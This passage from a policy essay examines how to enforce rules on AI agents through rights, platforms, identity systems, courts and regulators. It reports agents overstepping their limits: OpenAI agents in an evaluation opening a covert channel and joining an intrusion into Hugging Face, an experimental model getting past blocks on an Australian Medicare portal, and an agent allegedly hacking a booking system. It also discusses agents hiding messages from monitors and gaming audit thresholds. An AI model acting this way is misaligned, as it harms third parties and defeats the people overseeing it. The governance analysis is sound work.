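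A right not to be switched off would be less effective, in their view. People could not credibly promise to respect it as AI systems became more powerful, and it would benefit the system only by making people worse off. Property and contract rights also allow penalties of different sizes. A court could take a little money for a small violation and bar the system from certain business for a serious one, much as a dishonest lawyer can lose a licence.

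An AI system could use its wealth to gain power. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this danger and propose duties to go with the rights, such as a ban on improving its own abilities without human oversight. They also concede that a system would have no reason to cooperate if it could defeat people with almost no losses and had nothing to gain from trade.

Their argument assumes that the system expects to be shut down however it behaves. If good conduct would keep it running longer, the threat of shutdown already deters misconduct that people can detect. A simpler option for today's shopping agents is to have the owner pay a deposit, which puts something at stake without giving the agent any rights.

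### Crimes without a criminal

*Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) considers criminal punishment. One example is Random Darknet Shopper, an art project that received 100 dollars in bitcoin each week to buy something from an online marketplace. In 2015 it bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. Swiss police seized the program and its purchases, and later returned everything except the Ecstasy to the program's creators.

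The creators were easy to find in that case. For Abbott and Sarch, the hard cases are those where a program does something that would be a crime if a person did it, but nobody behind the program acted with a guilty mind. Punishing the AI system in such cases could deter similar conduct and express society's condemnation.

Sceptics argue that a program has no guilty mind, so punishing it makes as little sense as hitting a crashed computer. Abbott and Sarch answer that the law already convicts corporations and that some offences do not require a guilty mind. The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy goes further, arguing that any entity that meets every element of an offence can be criminally liable.

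Abbott and Sarch nevertheless argue against punishing AI systems. They think it could confuse the concepts of criminal law, hurt people other than the offender, and lead to ever more rights for AI systems. In their view, modest changes to the criminal law for people, perhaps with broader civil liability, would bring substantially the same benefits with less disruption. Salib and Goldstein, by contrast, consider rights for AI systems necessary for deterrence. The disagreement comes partly from the different systems they have in mind, because changing the law for people is a much better substitute for punishing AI systems while people can still control what their software does.

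### Whether punishing software shields its owner

A more practical objection is that owners could keep the profits while the software bears the penalties. Suppose an owner leaves 20 tokens in an A-corp and withdraws everything else it earns. With a 25 percent chance of detection, free-riding earns the company 15.4 tokens per round and costs it an average of 5 in fines. The owner gains an average of 10.4 tokens per round, even though the law punishes the company as intended.

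Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which owners normally lose no more than their stake in the company. They argue that courts can already "pierce the veil" and make owners pay personally if they gave the company too little money, mixed its funds with their own or used it to hide fraud. An owner who ordered the wrongdoing, or who carelessly created a harmful system, would also remain liable. If these rules prove too weak, Arbel and colleagues would accept unlimited liability.

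These replies answer the claim that owners would escape liability entirely, but they rely largely on lawsuits after the harm. A victim who has lost 5 tokens will not sue to find out whether an A-corp had enough capital. Limited liability also gives the owner less reason to prevent harm that exceeds the company's value.

A required deposit would close much of this gap in advance. If the A-corp had to keep 62 tokens where neither its AI manager nor its owner could withdraw them, free-riding would lose money on average. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an owner might otherwise take all the A-corp's assets as dividends and close it. The enforcer would therefore have to hold the deposit until the last audit ended, even if the A-corp had already closed.

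## Platforms and shared infrastructure as enforcers

Marketplaces, payment services and other platforms where agents interact could hold deposits and punish violations. They can refuse entry, record what happens on their own software and close an account without going to court. But an enforcer also has to observe an agent's conduct, attribute it to the right agent or owner, decide whether the conduct broke a rule, impose a penalty, and hear appeals in case it made a mistake.

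A weakness at any step of enforcement reduces deterrence. Suppose a platform notices 80 percent of violations, traces 80 percent of those to an owner, rules correctly on 80 percent of the traced cases, and collects 80 percent of the resulting fines. Only about 41 percent of violators would pay. In the seven-player game, a fine of 30 tokens deters free-riding only if just over half of violators pay, so each step would have to succeed about 85 percent of the time. Appeals strengthen deterrence if they mostly reverse wrongful fines, because contributors then expect to lose less to fines than free-riders do.

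### What a platform can observe

A marketplace can log the orders, payments and messages that pass through its software. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a supervised market built around such records. The Google DeepMind researchers worry that many agents with limited skills could together reach general intelligence, although nobody had built or tested such a combination. In their market, agents reach the outside world only through controlled channels, and a ledger stores their transactions and decisions. Each entry includes a code computed from the previous one, so altering an old entry creates a mismatch with the later ones. This exposes tampering but doesn't stop anyone from recording false information.

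Logs do not record everything an agent does. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies the economic idea of hidden action, where one party cannot see how much effort another makes, to supervisor agents that delegate tasks. Platforms face the same difficulty. A platform can see that a shopping agent reported no fraudulent sellers, but not whether it looked for any.

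An enforcer could judge results instead. In Rauba and colleagues' example, a miner who works hard finds gold two thirds of the time and one who shirks a third of the time, so a large enough bonus for gold makes hard work worthwhile. Fines for bad results are harder to use because contributors get fined too. Suppose a platform fines every bad result, and free-riders have bad results in two thirds of rounds and contributors in one third. To deter free-riding in the seven-player game, the fine must be at least 46.2 tokens. Contributors would then lose an average of 15.4 tokens a round and keep only 16.6, less than the 20 they would have without cooperating. The platform would have to return the fines to its members to make joining worthwhile.

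Agents may also find channels that nobody monitors. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents were meant to work in isolation during a cybersecurity evaluation. They found an unauthorised way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A platform that checked only its official channels could miss such coordination until it had done damage.

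Even in the official channels, Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to stay just below any fixed threshold that triggers a check. They recommend changing the tests and hiding them from agents, as financial auditors do. Agents must still be able to foresee a penalty for it to deter them, so a platform can publish what it forbids and how large the fine is without revealing how it looks for violations.

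### Linking an agent to its owner

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes three tools for attribution. Identity binding verifies a person or company and links an agent's actions to them, much as a licence plate links a car to a driver. Certification provides a claim about the agent that others can check, such as which tools it can use. An agent ID identifies one running copy of an agent and can carry its certificates and a link to its owner. A platform could use this ID to stop the copy that caused harm and leave the others running.

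A login token identifies a user to one service, but it cannot connect an agent's activity across services or link a sub-agent to the agent that created it. Platforms have their own reasons to want better identification, such as preventing fraud. Chan and colleagues mention a person who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and streaming it from fake accounts.

A platform cannot simply recognise an agent by its behaviour, because the same prompt may produce different actions each time. *AI Identity* (2026) gives this as a reason agents need credentials, and describes a proposed standard that ties an agent's credentials to its human or organisational owner. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) reports a working prototype that checks the operator's biometric data and produces a cryptographic proof of which program ran. Such a proof would stop an owner from registering one agent and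 running another. But it does not show that the program followed the platform's rules, and a biometric check cannot reveal that the registered operator is acting for somebody else.

Tomašev and colleagues would admit an agent to their market only after verifying its legal owner, even if another agent created it. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could keep the owner's name private and release it when somebody needs it for legal action. They warn that this weaker anonymity could still discourage whistleblowers, and that thieves could steal an agent's ID. Their paper is a research agenda, and it leaves open which actions to link to an owner and when to require IDs.

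### Verdicts, penalties and appeals

Ordinary software can decide simple cases, such as whether a file arrived on time. For questions of quality, Tomašev and colleagues propose an AI judge that gives a pass or fail verdict. A smart contract, which is a program that makes or withholds a payment automatically, would then carry out the verdict. Since an agent might manipulate the judge, they want independent bodies to supply judges and test them strictly.

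The platform could then revoke the agent's ID, freeze its deposit, slow its requests or charge it more for each transaction. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest charging a fee to write to a shared database, with higher fees for entries that more closely resemble existing ones. On the list of fraudulent sellers, this would discourage agents from copying reports to look like contributors. But it would also penalise an agent that independently confirmed another's finding. The researchers acknowledge that redundancy is sometimes useful, and that many of their measures still need to be developed.

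Törnberg emphasizes appeals more. An institution should record each decision with its reasons and let an independent reviewer overturn it. As with repeated audits, a second review adds little if the same model does both.

Törnberg built MoltJournal, a scientific journal for AI research agents, to test these ideas. It has machine-readable rules and a public log of activity and decisions. The people or organisations that operate the agents are accountable for them. Törnberg proposes comparing matched groups of agents under different rules, but has not yet reported any results or any case of the journal sanctioning an agent.

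### Rules outside the agent

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set out the theory behind their market experiment in a companion paper led by Pierucci, *Institutional AI: A Governance Framework for Distributional AGI Safety* (2026). They argue that training and instructions cannot guarantee good conduct, because a capable agent may develop its own goals and override instructions that conflict with them. Their framework therefore puts the rules outside the agent, in a public list called the manifest. One program, the Oracle, checks recorded actions and messages against the manifest, and another, the Controller, imposes the penalties.

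The manifest uses a grammar that Crawford and Ostrom developed for human institutions. A full rule specifies who it applies to, what they must, may or must not do, under what conditions, and what happens if they break it. An example is "Members must contribute 20 tokens in every round or else pay 30." Without the "or else," it is only a norm, and the researchers classify safety training and written prompts as norms.

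In the market experiment, firms moved between standings defined in a public file called a graph. The simplest graph has two standings, active and suspended, and about three settings. A version with warnings and fines allows milder responses to small violations, but it has at least 18 settings and is harder to calibrate. Regaining good standing through later good conduct differs from an appeal, which lets an agent argue that it did nothing wrong.

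The researchers claim that checking an institution takes less work than checking its members. A thousand agents form 499,500 pairs, and any pair might behave badly together even if each agent behaves well alone. The designer checks the institution's graph once, however many agents there are, and then only has to track each agent's standing. But checking the graph includes confirming that penalties exceed the gains from misconduct, and those gains can depend on how agents work together.

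The mathematical argument leaves this problem open because it shows only that no agent gains by breaking a rule alone if the penalty is larger than its gain. In the team's simulated market, competing is already each firm's best response to a competing rival, so almost no penalty should be needed by this test, yet the firms divided the market. A designer has to calculate what agents can gain by breaking the rules together and allow for the chance that they escape detection, because the equation assumes that every violation is penalized.

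The market simulation is the only test of the framework that the team reports. It plans further work on fake news and credit markets.

### Can an institution ignore what agents want?

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues claim that agents can keep any goals, even a preference for deception, as long as the institution makes misconduct unprofitable. This would be a great advantage because nobody can yet read a model's goals reliably. But the claim holds only if agents respond to incentives, enforcers can detect violations, and agents cannot move to a platform without rules.

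The equation subtracts the penalty from the agent's payoff, so it assumes that the agent values what the enforcer takes. The designer can ignore most of an agent's goals, but must know whether those goals give it a reason to avoid the penalty. An agent with such a reason may still fail to avoid the penalty, since many models in Bin Tareaf's benchmark made poor choices about their own payoffs.

An institution can block an agent's actions as well as deduct points. A suspended agent cannot trade, whatever its goals are. Suspension works well against agents that break rules repeatedly, but it comes too late if a single violation does all the harm.

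The researchers also present their framework as a complement to training. They propose recording how agents behave under effective rules and training later models to imitate that behaviour. If this worked, the models would be more inclined to comply before any penalty applied, but the institution would no longer be neutral about agents' dispositions because it would be changing them.

Tomašev and colleagues avoid the problem by not claiming neutrality. They would require every agent to meet standards of alignment, resistance to attack and reliable shutdown before it entered the market. Market rules, monitoring and outside regulation would add more layers of protection. The layers help most if they fail for different reasons, which is less likely if the agents, monitors and judges all run on similar models. Still, this layered approach is easier to defend than one that relies on incentives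 alone.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues recognise that enforcers need to see violations, and cite research on agents hiding messages in prices, timing and product descriptions. An enforcer may not need to read the messages if it can see the result. The program in their market, for example, fined firms for dividing products without finding any agreement. This approach works less well for violations with no public result, such as secretly copying a customer's data.

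The mathematical model has a fixed set of players who cannot leave, so it does not cover what happens when another platform offers looser rules.

### Sanctions that never triggered

In *Deliberative Curation*, Johnson (2026) designs rules for a shared knowledge base. A proposed entry is added if no agent objects within a set time. If one does, reviewers discuss the entry and vote, with votes from reviewers with good records counting more, and an arbitrator settles unclear results. Agents that break the rules face warnings, limits on their activity, suspension and finally a ban.

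Many agents do not remember earlier interactions, so they may not know they have been warned. Johnson therefore has the software enforce each restriction directly and lets agents and their operators look up their standing. At higher levels, the platform notifies the operator, who can repair the agent. The platform temporarily quarantines agents that seem to be malfunctioning instead of sanctioning them. A dishonest agent could try to qualify for quarantine by making random errors, but the time limit reduces what it would gain.

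Johnson tested part of this design on 100 simulated agents. The agents did not use language models but followed scripts that made them, for example, honest, lazy or malicious. When 40 percent of the agents were honest, 82.6 percent of accepted entries were good, compared with 79.1 percent under a simple majority vote. When 25 percent were honest, the figures were 80.7 and 74.0 percent. Of the features tested, hiding votes until everyone had voted helped most, improving accuracy by more than 8 percentage points.

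In 30 runs of 500 rounds for each population, no agent committed enough violations to trigger even the lowest level of sanction, and switching sanctions off changed none of the reported results. Johnson suggests that the voting weights may have limited the damage before sanctions became necessary, or that the thresholds may have been too lenient.

The simulation also could not have shown deterrence, because its scripted agents behave the same way whether or not they face a ban. A test of deterrence would need agents that can read the rules and adapt to them, as well as thresholds low enough for some agents to reach.

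The reported error rates are also confusing. The results list 3.3 percent of honest and malfunctioning agents (6.8 percent in the harsher setting) as sanctioned at the second level or above, but the text says no sanctions occurred. The same percentages appear for the runs with sanctions switched off, so they probably count something other than penalties. Johnson states that the simulation provides no direct evidence that sanctions are necessary or effective. A platform that adopted the design would be relying on the experience of human communities to justify the sanctions.

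### Who pays and who checks the enforcer

A single platform can fund enforcement with a compulsory fee. The seven-player game needs 3.6 audits a round. If each audit costs 5 tokens, every member pays about 2.6 tokens a round and keeps 29.4, compared with 20 if nobody cooperated.

Enforcement that several platforms share is harder to fund. A common register of banned agents helps even the platforms that did none of the investigating, so platforms can free-ride on it as the shopping agents can on their list. Chan and colleagues point out that agent IDs are useful only if others recognise them, whereas tools for reviewing or undoing an agent's actions help even the first platform to adopt them. A platform acting alone therefore has more reason to invest in those tools than in IDs.

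Törnberg suggests that operators earn credits by reviewing other agents' papers and use those credits to submit their own. If each submission needs three reviews, an operator might have to provide three reviews for every paper it submits. This addresses second-order free-riding by making reviewing a condition of access. But agents could write superficial reviews or approve one another's work, so someone would have to check the reviews.

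A platform may also earn money from the agents it polices. In the inspection game, where an audit cost the auditor 2 tokens and catching a violation earned it 10, agents broke the rule 20 percent of the time. If expelling a violator also loses the platform 5 tokens in future fees, it gains only 5 from each catch, and violations rise to 40 percent. An insurer has a better incentive because it pays when an insured agent causes harm. Tomašev and colleagues propose that insurers charge riskier agents more and refuse those without adequate controls.

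They also warn that whoever captures the central registry, ledger or judges could disable the rules or use them to harm others. Their market would give several independent bodies the authority to investigate and intervene. Johnson's simulation gives a small reason to avoid a single decision-maker. When one agent with a high reputation made every decision, a smaller share of accepted entries were good than under a majority vote (69.0 percent, or 62.1 percent in the harsher setting).

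### When agents can choose their platform

Strict platforms can compete with lax ones if each platform's benefits go only to its own members. A strict platform that leaves each member 29.4 tokens a round is then more attractive than a lax one where nobody contributes and everyone keeps 20. This may be why people moved into the sanctioning institution in the experiment by Gürerk and colleagues. But if outsiders share the benefits, an agent can join a lax platform and free-ride on the strict one's members.

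On a marketplace, dishonest sellers prefer weak enforcement and buyers prefer strong enforcement. A strict marketplace can attract buyers if they can tell that it is strict. Chan and colleagues hope for a similar "race to the top" among agents, in which developers seek certificates because others prefer to deal with certified agents. Tomašev and colleagues fear the opposite if safety checks make agents slower and more expensive, and want certified agents to command higher prices. The same reasoning applies to platforms, whose checks also cost money.

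Certificates help only if they are reliable. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices but often did not do the checks it claimed to do. A 2009 study by Edelman found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without one. Platforms could likewise attract customers by advertising enforcement they do not provide.

An agent can escape a ban by moving to a platform that ignores bans imposed elsewhere, even if that platform enforces its own rules. Suppose an agent earns 32 tokens a round on its current platform and could earn 30 on a rival. Over ten rounds, a ban would cost it 20 tokens. If audits catch half of violations, the expected loss is only 10 tokens, less than the 15.4 it gains by free-riding once. A deposit could make up the difference, but a platform that requires one may lose honest agents to a rival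 that does not.

Platforms could share records of sanctions, using IDs that remain linked to each agent's owner. Agents would then find it harder to escape sanctions by switching platforms, but a false report that got an agent banned from one marketplace could shut it out of all of them. Each platform would need to know how strong the evidence was and whether the agent had appealed.

Tomašev and colleagues want every agent market to meet basic safety standards under international agreements, so that misaligned agents have no "safe havens." Platforms could agree on such standards among themselves, but those that attract business by being lax have the least reason to sign. Holding those platforms to the standards would require someone with authority over them.

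## Courts and regulators as enforcers

Courts and regulators have authority over platforms and over the firms that build and use AI agents. An agent owns nothing a court could seize unless the law gives it legal status, so today's law penalises the people and firms behind it. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency in the United States, sees no reason to change this. The Indian Express article *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* reports him saying that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?"

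A penalty on a firm affects its agents' conduct indirectly. The firm decides how to train the model, which websites its agents can reach and how closely to monitor them, and it has reason to spend more on these precautions if failures cost it more. In the deterrence condition, the gain g is then whatever the firm saves by leaving out a precaution, even if it gains nothing from the violation itself.

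Unlike Ferguson's tool, which follows instructions, an OpenAI agent did something in June 2026 that nobody had asked for. The case shows how far the law could respond.

### The agent and the Medicare portal

IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) relays OpenAI's account of an incident involving an experimental model. OpenAI was training and evaluating the model, which it did not intend to release and which lacked the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions, and the model was supposed to use published statistics. Instead, it found a way into non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, where it ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that anyone's medical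 records were accessed.

An OpenAI agent's hack of Australia's Medicare web portal may have been the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the portal had blocks that told the agent "no" and that the agent found a way around them, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

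This case is easy in one respect, because OpenAI was both developer and deployer. It built the model, ran it and set the task, so no other firm could share the blame.

### Liability, fines and audits

The law has three main ways to hold a firm accountable for what its AI agents do. Under civil liability, a victim can sue the firm for compensation. A regulator can fine the firm for breaking a rule, even if no one can prove a loss. Mandatory audits check the firm's precautions before anything goes wrong, but they are effective only if failing one has consequences.

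| Method | Who detects | Who decides | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil liability | The victim | A court | The firm compensates the victim |
| Regulatory fine | The regulator, often from reports or complaints | The regulator or a court | The firm pays the state |
| Mandatory audit | An independent auditor | The auditor reports, and a regulator decides on any penalty | The firm usually pays for the audit |

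Civil liability would have been a weak deterrent in the Medicare case. Services Australia, which runs the portal, lost some staff time and had to take an outdated website offline. Albanese called the direct effects minor but warned that a similar incident elsewhere could be more serious. Compensation covers only the loss that occurred, so a firm whose agent happens to break into an unimportant system pays little for conduct that could have been disastrous. A regulator can instead base a fine on the risk.

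### Eighty-three days

All three methods depend on somebody finding out. Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages that the government released in November.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent enters the portal |
| August 12 | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident |
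| September 10 | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia |
| September 11 | Agency staff see the email during a daily check |
| September 15 | Staff confirm the weakness, inform Australia's signals intelligence agency and take the portal offline |
| September 19 | The Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
| September 24 | The government tells the public |

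OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the incident and at least 29 more days to report it. It was looking for such incidents only because its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July had led it to review billions of earlier training and evaluation runs. Services Australia never noticed the intrusion. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on October 6 that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email.

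So the firm that stood to be punished was also the only party that knew there was anything to punish, and it controlled much of the evidence. In its September 10 email, OpenAI wrote that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, and a briefing for the responsible minister repeated this eight days later. But a late-September account relayed by IT-Online lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more in the meantime, but a regulator that had decided on a penalty after the first email would have relied on incomplete information.

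Victims may not want publicity either. Services Australia's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent. An agency embarrassed by its own weak defences has some reason to settle quietly, and if it does, other agencies don't learn from the case.

### An apology and no penalty

OpenAI admitted in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models had accessed government websites without authorisation, and apologised. Kwon repeated the apology at the hearing in Sydney. He said the company had delayed notifying people because it wanted to understand the facts first, but had learned to notify them even when it had only partial information. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public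 glare* (2026).

OpenAI did change its conduct. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports Kwon's statement that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, with an alarm if they use the internet in unintended ways. OpenAI had reported another hack to the government of New South Wales within 48 hours, much faster than the earlier 83 days, although the new precautions evidently didn't prevent that second hack.

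OpenAI made these changes although no court or regulator had penalised it. It had lost the goodwill of a government whose favour it wanted, and it faced possible new laws. Pressure can therefore change a firm's behaviour without a fine, at least when the incident is famous and the firm wants to do business in the country. The case is weak evidence of how an obscure deployer would behave after a breach unreported in the press.

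Criminal law did not produce a penalty either. *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, from the news aggregator HeadTopics, reports that the Australian Federal Police told the parliamentary inquiry they had not begun an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. HeadTopics also states that the agent broke no current law, but the government has not confirmed this. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese did not directly answer a journalist who asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because its conduct was technically legal.

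On November 10, his government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had commissioned, but did not publish the review's findings. It plans a regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on firms that breach safety obligations, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents quickly. The review also suggested an offence of failure to prevent harm, which a company would commit if it developed a model that engaged in harmful conduct and had not taken reasonable steps to stop that conduct.

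This offence would not require proof that anyone at the company meant the agent to break in. As described, though, it covers the company that developed the model, and it might not cover a deployer that gave reckless instructions to a well-behaved model.

None of this is law yet, though the government intends to introduce AI legislation in 2027. The recommendation on reporting, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is only that the government "consider" a mandatory, time-limited scheme.

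### Making it pay to report

ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told Parliament in October that they would welcome mandatory reporting and conceded that disclosure was currently up to them. Breaking a duty to report incidents needs its own penalty, because larger fines for the incidents themselves give firms more reason to hide them.

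Let L be the penalty for the incident, K the extra penalty for hiding it, and d the probability that the regulator finds out anyway. A firm that reports pays L. One that hides the incident pays L + K with probability d. Reporting is therefore the cheaper choice when

K ≥ L × (1 − d) / d

If d is 10 percent, the penalty for hiding an incident must be at least nine times L, the penalty for the incident itself. If firms that report promptly pay only half of L, a penalty of four times L for hiding is enough. HeadTopics reports that the Australian government expects to give firms that report promptly some protection from penalties. This leniency means an incident costs the firm less, so L may have to be higher to keep firms careful.

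### Statutory fines and audits

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose AI model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of 20 billion euros could be fined up to 600 million euros. If it expected a 10 percent chance of the maximum fine, it would have reason to take any required precaution that cost less than 60 million euros.

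To fine a provider for breaking the rules, the Commission must find that the provider did so intentionally or negligently. It can also fine a provider that withholds documents or refuses access to its model. These powers took effect only in August 2026, so completing a case by December would have been unusually fast.

The Act applies to providers that put models on the European market, wherever they are based. It might not cover a model that never left its developer's training environment, like the one in the Medicare case. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, find further gaps. Most of the Act's substantive obligations apply only to "high-risk" systems, a category that depends largely on intended use and excludes many agents. Legislators have postponed those obligations until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. National authorities and the EU's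 AI Office share enforcement, and Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents complicate this division of responsibility and could delay intervention.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires large developers to publish safety protocols and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If the Medicare breach had been reportable under such a law, the reporting deadline would have passed by mid-August.

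These fines are small compared with what it can cost to look for misconduct. The week before the hearing in Sydney, OpenAI said it was spending more than 500,000 US dollars a day to review past runs for it, according to Information Age. New York's largest fine for a first violation would cover less than two days of that review. The law doesn't require such a review, but a developer that never looks will have fewer incidents to report. To be effective, a law that requires reporting must therefore also require developers to look for incidents.

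Illinois SB 315 provides for annual independent audits of AI developers from 2028. An auditor would be unlikely to find incidents like the Medicare breach by sampling runs at random. Suppose a developer has a billion runs on record, 100 of which involved a break-in. An auditor who examines a million of them has just under a 10 percent chance of finding even one of the 100. An auditor does better to check the developer's precautions, for example by testing whether alarms work and whether staff investigate them.

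A firm that chooses and pays its own auditor can favour a lenient one. Two Californian bills from 2025 concern who checks AI systems. As introduced, AB 1405 would make AI auditors register with the state and let the public report their misconduct. SB 813 would let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and a certified developer would gain a defence against some lawsuits for injury or property damage. That would give developers a strong reason to seek certification, but victims could lose compensation if a certifier was careless.

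None of these measures is designed for harm that arises between agents with different owners. The EU AI Act's rules on systemic risk come closest, because they require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, including some from agents. But each developer is responsible only for its own model, so if agents running on three models cause harm that none would have caused alone, all three developers may have followed the rules. Gardhouse and colleagues call the underlying difficulty the many-hands problem. The Act divides duties among model providers, system providers and deployers, and relies on them to pass information along, which they may not do.

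### Subpoenas and a voluntary pledge

The United States has no comparable federal statute, so regulators there are using older laws. The FTC is investigating whether OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI firms broke federal laws against unfair and deceptive practices. When the investigation became public on September 30, 2026, the commission had not said whether it had found any violations (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

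Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that in October the agency demanded documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials. A day earlier, eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws. A subpoena does not establish guilt, but it requires a firm to hand over evidence. That addresses the weakness in the Medicare case, where the authorities had only what OpenAI chose to tell them.

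Leading AI companies signed an accord at the White House the day before the investigation became public. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) describes the accord as "self-regulatory". The Indian Express reported that the companies pledged to install safety systems against major risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and that the meeting produced no movement towards new regulation. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026).

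Like members of a sanctioning institution, firms that sign the accord choose to join and accept some scrutiny. The threat of punishment discourages free-riders from joining a sanctioning institution, but the accord has no legal enforcement, so a firm that plans to ignore it can still sign and get good publicity.

A pledge without penalties can still do some good, as talk alone did in the experiments by Ostrom, Walker and Gardner. But the groups that did best without fines talked before every round and saw their results almost at once, whereas an AI firm can break a safety pledge for months before anyone outside notices.

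The FTC could give the accord some force, perhaps unintentionally. Consumer law already forbids misleading the public about a product, so a firm that advertised an outside audit it never had might face a penalty. But this would reward vagueness, because a firm that promises nothing specific is harder to accuse of deception.

Ferguson attended the White House meeting and sits on the administration's AI task force, which, according to Engadget, aims more to further American industry leadership than to regulate. Australia's government hopes that American AI firms will invest there. Both have a conflict of interest, though a milder one than that of a platform that earns fees from the agents it polices.

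### The case for liability

Liability gives firms a financial reason to find risks and build protections before releasing a system, which is the central argument of Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. Liability also doesn't require legislators to anticipate each kind of harm. For example, an Australian user reportedly asked an agent to get him into a fully booked fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. No regulator would have written a rule for this case, but the person who lost the place could complain.

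Private parties can also sue when legislatures don't act. Ryan Clarkson, whose law firm has brought several cases against AI providers, argues that much of the enforcement can rely on existing consumer protection and product liability law. He describes firms like his as almost "private attorneys general."

People who favour liability disagree about when a firm should have to pay. Under strict liability, a firm pays whenever its agent causes harm, while under negligence it pays only if it failed to take reasonable precautions. Strict liability makes a developer count every expected loss, including losses from activities that are dangerous even when done carefully, so it may decide against giving an experimental model internet access. Under negligence, the developer can give the model access without being liable for the harm, as long as its precautions meet the standard.

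Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if the courts see AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to prove poor testing, monitoring or safeguards, which is hard while nobody agrees on what reasonable precautions are. Calo still expects negligence law to push companies towards better controls, as it has in computer security.

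The Medicare case shows how the standard can rise. In June, OpenAI could argue that nobody had expected a research model to break into a government website to look up a statistic. After the Hugging Face attack and the Medicare breach, a developer that trained a similar model without monitoring its internet use would find that argument much harder to make, so the first victims of a new kind of harm have weaker claims than later victims.

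The European Union is moving closer to strict liability. From December 2026, a new directive will make it easier to claim compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software. Only individuals can claim under it, so a public agency in Services Australia's position could not use it.

### When it is unclear whose agent did it

A court cannot apply either standard until it knows whose agent caused the harm and how. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, argues, however, that courts often don't need to look inside the software. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone.

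Her reply answers the problem of opaque models better than the problem of unidentified ones. A car has a licence plate, but an agent that breaks into a server may leave nothing that identifies its owner. Without OpenAI's email, Services Australia would have had nobody to sue. Agent IDs would help identify agents whose owners follow the rules.

Several parties may also share responsibility. In the fitness case, a victim might blame the user, the company that built the agent, the developer of the model or the cloud provider that hosted it. If the model is open, its developer may not know who is using it. Lior thinks leading AI developers are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, with hosts and deployers bearing a share if their choices contributed to the harm. This gives victims an obvious defendant, but if the developer pays nearly all the damages, deployers have less reason to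 be careful.

### Harms larger than a firm's assets

A court cannot collect more than a firm has, so a firm with few assets will ignore most of a large risk. Suppose a deployer worth 1 million dollars uses an agent that has a 2 percent chance each year of causing 10 million dollars of harm. A precaution that costs 50,000 dollars a year would reduce the chance to 0.5 percent, saving potential victims an average of 150,000 dollars a year, three times its cost. But the deployer can lose at most 1 million dollars, so it would save only 15,000 dollars a year on average and will not pay for the precaution.

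Compulsory insurance can correct this. If the law requires the deployer to carry 10 million dollars of cover, and the insurer charges exactly the expected loss, the premium is 200,000 dollars without the precaution and 50,000 with it. Spending 50,000 dollars on the precaution then saves the deployer 150,000 in premiums. Many countries require drivers to carry insurance for much the same reason. Insurance is also easier for a small owner to afford than a deposit equal to the whole possible loss.

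The correction works only if the insurer can tell who takes precautions, so insurers would need audits too. An insurer that can't tell must charge careful and careless deployers the same premium, and taking precautions then saves a deployer nothing. Insurance would then make deployers less careful than they were when $1 million of their own money was at risk, though victims would at least get paid.

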